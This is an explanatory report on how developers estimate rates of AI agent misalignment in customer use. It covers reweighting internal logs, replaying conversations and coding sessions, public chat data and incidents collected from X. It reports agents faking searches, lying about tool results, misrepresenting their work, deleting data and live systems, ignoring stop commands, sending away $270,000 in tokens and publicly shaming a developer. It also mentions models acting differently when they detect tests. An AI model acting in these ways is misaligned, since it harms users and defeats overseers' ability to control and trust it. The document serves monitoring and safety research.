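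In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all tool use by customers' GPT-6 Astra agents for misalignment, with a system that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as parallel to the internal one. Using the same monitor makes comparison easier, but it doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity. If a monitor catches 80% of incidents in coding and 40% in office work, a group that only codes could appear to have twice the incident rate of a group that only does office work, even if their true rates are the same.

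Some differences between internal and outside use raise the internal rate relative to the outside one and others lower it, so the developer needs to know how large each difference is. Suppose the internal rate is two incidents per million runs. If pre-release models and long runs make internal use five times as risky, and nothing else differs, the outside rate is 0.4 per million. If the only difference is that inexperienced users and hostile inputs make outside use 10 times as risky, the outside rate is 20 per million. If both differences apply, it is four per million.

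### Reweighting by task type

A developer can correct for a different mix of tasks if it knows the incident rate for each type. It multiplies each internal rate by that task type's share of outside use and adds the results:

estimated outside rate = sum over task types of (outside share × internal rate)

Suppose coding agents cause one incident per million runs and agents doing other work cause 20:

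| Task type | Incidents per million runs | Share of internal runs | Share of outside runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 95% | 40% |
| Other work | 20 | 5% | 60% |
| **Overall rate per million** | | **1.95** | **12.4** |

The internal rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 incidents per million runs, while the outside estimate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4. A developer that applied the internal rate to 100 million outside runs would expect 195 incidents instead of 1,240, even though agents behave the same way on each type of task in both places.

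The estimate is much less precise than the internal rate because it relies on a small part of the log. If the developer has 10 million internal runs, only 500,000 are other work, and those contain about 10 incidents. Ten incidents are compatible with an expected count of 4.8 to 18.4, so the outside rate could be from about 6 to 22 per million.

With one million internal runs, the developer would expect one incident in other work and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If it saw none, the formula would give an outside rate of about 0.4 per million, 30 times too low. It is safer to use the rule of three, which for zero incidents in 50,000 runs gives an upper limit of 60 per million for other work. At that limit, other work alone would contribute 36 per million to the outside rate.

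Reweighting assumes that an employee's coding run is as risky as a customer's. The developer can make this more plausible by dividing runs into narrower types, for instance by the agent's permissions, the length of the run and the reasoning setting. But if it divided other work, which had 10 incidents, into 20 narrower types, at least half of them would have no incidents and an estimated rate of zero.

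Comparisons between models, like absolute rates, may not carry over from internal to outside use. Suppose a new model halves the incident rate in coding and leaves the rate in other work unchanged. The internal rate falls by 24%, from 1.95 to 1.475 per million, but the outside rate falls by less than 2%, from 12.4 to 12.2. To predict the effect on customers, the developer has to compare the models separately for each type of task.

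### Task types that employees never use

Reweighting can't account for tasks that don't appear in the internal logs, because the developer has no incident rate for them. Suppose 10% of outside runs involve agents managing people's money, and no employee uses an agent for this. If the other 90% average 12.4 incidents per million runs, they contribute about 11.2 per million to the overall rate. The money-management runs might add almost nothing, but if they cause 200 incidents per million runs, they add 20 and raise the overall rate to about 31 per million.

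Leaving these tasks out of the formula and scaling up the rest assumes that they are as risky, on average, as the rest. The developer could instead report the rate for the 90% it can estimate and state the missing share. To cover everything, it needs evidence from outside the company, for example from a limited group of customers who try the agent under close monitoring.

Internal logs can also include a task type without the stakes it has in outside use. An employee who asks an agent to tidy a test inbox and a customer who connects an agent to 10 years of email are both doing "email management", but only the customer's agent can destroy something valuable.

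### Replaying customers' conversations

Instead of adjusting employees' incident rates, a developer can test a new model on inputs from outside users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a user's message at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep everything up to that message and discard the rest.
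2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model judge to check the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and calculate how often each occurs.
4. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The 20 kinds included disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers compared the forecasts with "Challenging Prompts", an existing set of tests made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This set covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

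The first test was whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. Among changes of at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, which neither the old nor the new models produced in response to the prompts, so it predicted no change and was marked wrong. Without those three cases, the score would be nine out of 10 for the simulation and seven out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation did predict those three changes correctly, but with so few cases the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

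The second test was whether the simulation could predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly 10 times larger. For GPT-5.4, the biggest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

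A much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, also did well. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 behaviours, but not on average. It did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, although the developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

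The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fairly strict test. Williams and colleagues finalized them before anyone on the team looked at the results, but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. They then found and corrected mistakes in the baselines, which made the simulation look worse. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### Where the errors came from

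Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations:

- **The environment.** They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its real rates. The model and inputs were the same, so any gap came from the simulation, for example from tools that behaved unrealistically.
- **The inputs.** They compared the simulated rates on GPT-5.4's conversations with those on GPT-5.2's. The model and environment were the same, so any gap came from changes in what users asked.

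Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a change in inputs need not ruin a forecast. But both sets of inputs came from ChatGPT users only a few months apart, and a developer's engineers differ from its customers much more than that.

Even within ChatGPT, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. OpenAI also cautions in its GPT-5.5 system card that replayed estimates reflect one point in time. A developer that reweights its internal rates therefore needs recent figures for the mix of tasks in outside use.

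Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the rates measured in replayed conversations.

### The rarest failures a replay can measure

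OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misalignment. They found none in about 700,000 real conversations, and calculated that any new kind must occur at a rate below 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations. They assumed they would need at least 10 cases to recognise a new pattern, and a behaviour at that rate would almost certainly produce that many, with an average of 20. This limit is about seven times as high as the rule of three would give for the same number of conversations, and it would be higher still if the researchers needed more than 10 cases.

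The audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so it would have revealed the problem before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, so this result is weak evidence that the audit would detect a new kind of severe incident from two or three examples.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could detect rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. This works only if the old conversations contain the situation that triggers the failure. If a new model comes with a tool that no earlier model had, developers have no past conversations involving that tool to replay.

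### Replaying employees' coding sessions

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change the world around them. If a new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the log doesn't contain the result. Running the command on the company's live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, all of which had a full record of the code at the time. To make its responses realistic, the second model could consult:

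- the original session, so that a repeated command would get the same result;
- a copy of the code from that moment, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of real responses from other sessions;
- read-only versions of the company's network services.

Another model then compared the real and simulated continuations and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a later simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the judge, the judge chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

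Unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools always worked could give an incident rate that was too low. The original session helps the simulator reproduce these failures. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that these failures also prompt models to mention that they might be in a test.

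When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions. OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

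These results support using employees' past sessions to predict employees' future ones. They don't test whether employees' sessions predict customers' sessions, since both the inputs and the later measurements came from inside OpenAI. The number of tasks also limits what the results can show about the worst incidents. If a type of incident appeared in none of 54,000 simulated tasks, its rate could still be as high as 56 per million.

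### The test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay a developer's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT study with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. This was a harder test of whether results from one population apply to another, because the users, period and tasks all differed from those the researchers wanted to make predictions about.

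Researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations from a different group of people were therefore still useful for roughly estimating how often a chatbot misbehaves.

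Public chats were much less useful for predicting misalignment related to agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six kinds of misalignment that seem most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since it is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for misalignment in general. It is still plausible that the errors would be larger for these behaviours, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

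Sheahan and Carroll compared their predictions with ChatGPT conversations, few of which involve long agent runs, so the errors could be even larger for real agents. They recommend that developers help create public datasets of agents' work and check the datasets against private logs.

Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a judge often needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

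### From chat failures to severe agent incidents

The ChatGPT results show that a developer can often predict a fairly common failure to within a factor of two if it replays inputs from the right population. This is a reason to replay customers' own agent sessions, where their agreements allow it, instead of adjusting a rate measured from employees' use. But Williams and colleagues excluded the outside traffic where a developer would expect to find most agents: business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programs that use OpenAI's models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with attached files.

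The measured failures were also far more common than severe incidents. GPT-5.4's failure rates ranged from about 22 to 3,200 per million replies. A method can be accurate across that range and still provide no information about an event that happens once in 10 million runs.

Simulating only one reply is another limitation. A chatbot can fabricate a fact in one reply, but the Anthropic break-ins took hundreds or thousands of actions. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat. Simulating more steps may still help with agents, because a small difference early in a run can determine whether the agent ever reaches an outside system.

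Forecast errors that are tolerable for common failures may be too large for severe ones. A developer that forecast 10 severe incidents a year would see 210 if its forecast were too low by a factor of 21, as the forecast for calculator hacking was.

### Incidents that users report in public

Public reports provide evidence about outside use that doesn't depend on the developer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems pursuing goals against their users' wishes or hiding what they did. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9 on how strong and credible the evidence was and how serious the behaviour seemed. After merging duplicates, they counted 698 incidents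 that scored at least 5.

Most of the incidents were near the threshold. Only 182 scored 6 or more, and 30 scored 7 or more. In the highest-scoring incident, an 8, a volunteer for a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents, but some incidents caused serious losses. One coding agent destroyed a company's live systems, including two and a half years of students' work.

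The total is uncertain because so few of the screened posts counted that even a small false positive rate could inflate it substantially. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with people slightly better than two people agreed with each other, but 52 posts are too few to measure such a small rate. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 that passed before merging would be false positives.

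Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the increase. But several popular agents came out during those months. If people ran agents five times as often by the end, the number of incidents per run would have stayed about the same.

Like METR's catalogue, the collection can't give an incident rate without a count of runs. Nobody knows what share of incidents users posted. Suppose people ran agents 100 million times in the final month. The 319 posted incidents would imply a rate of about 32 per million runs if users posted one incident in 10, and about 3,200 per million if they posted one in 1,000.

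The posts also overrepresent some kinds of incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X has many technology professionals, that dramatic behaviour is more likely to prompt a post, and that confidentiality prevents many employees from sharing transcripts. Incidents that agents hid are missing too. A developer can't correct for these biases by reweighting, because it doesn't know how likely each kind of incident was to be posted.

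The collection is more useful for finding task types that are missing from internal logs. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, someone asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund for a small payment, and it sent them about $270,000 worth of tokens. A developer whose employees use agents only for coding could not estimate incident rates for either kind of work from its internal logs.

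Shaffer Shane and colleagues call for data from developers' own monitoring to supply the missing rates. OpenAI could get these rates from its monitoring of customers' GPT-6 Astra agents if it confirmed the incidents and counted the runs for each type of task. It could then reweight its internal rates to match customers' mix of tasks and compare the result with the rate measured among customers. If the internal and customer rates differed within a single task type, the cause would have to be something other than the mix of tasks, such as the users, their agents' access or the monitor's sensitivity.
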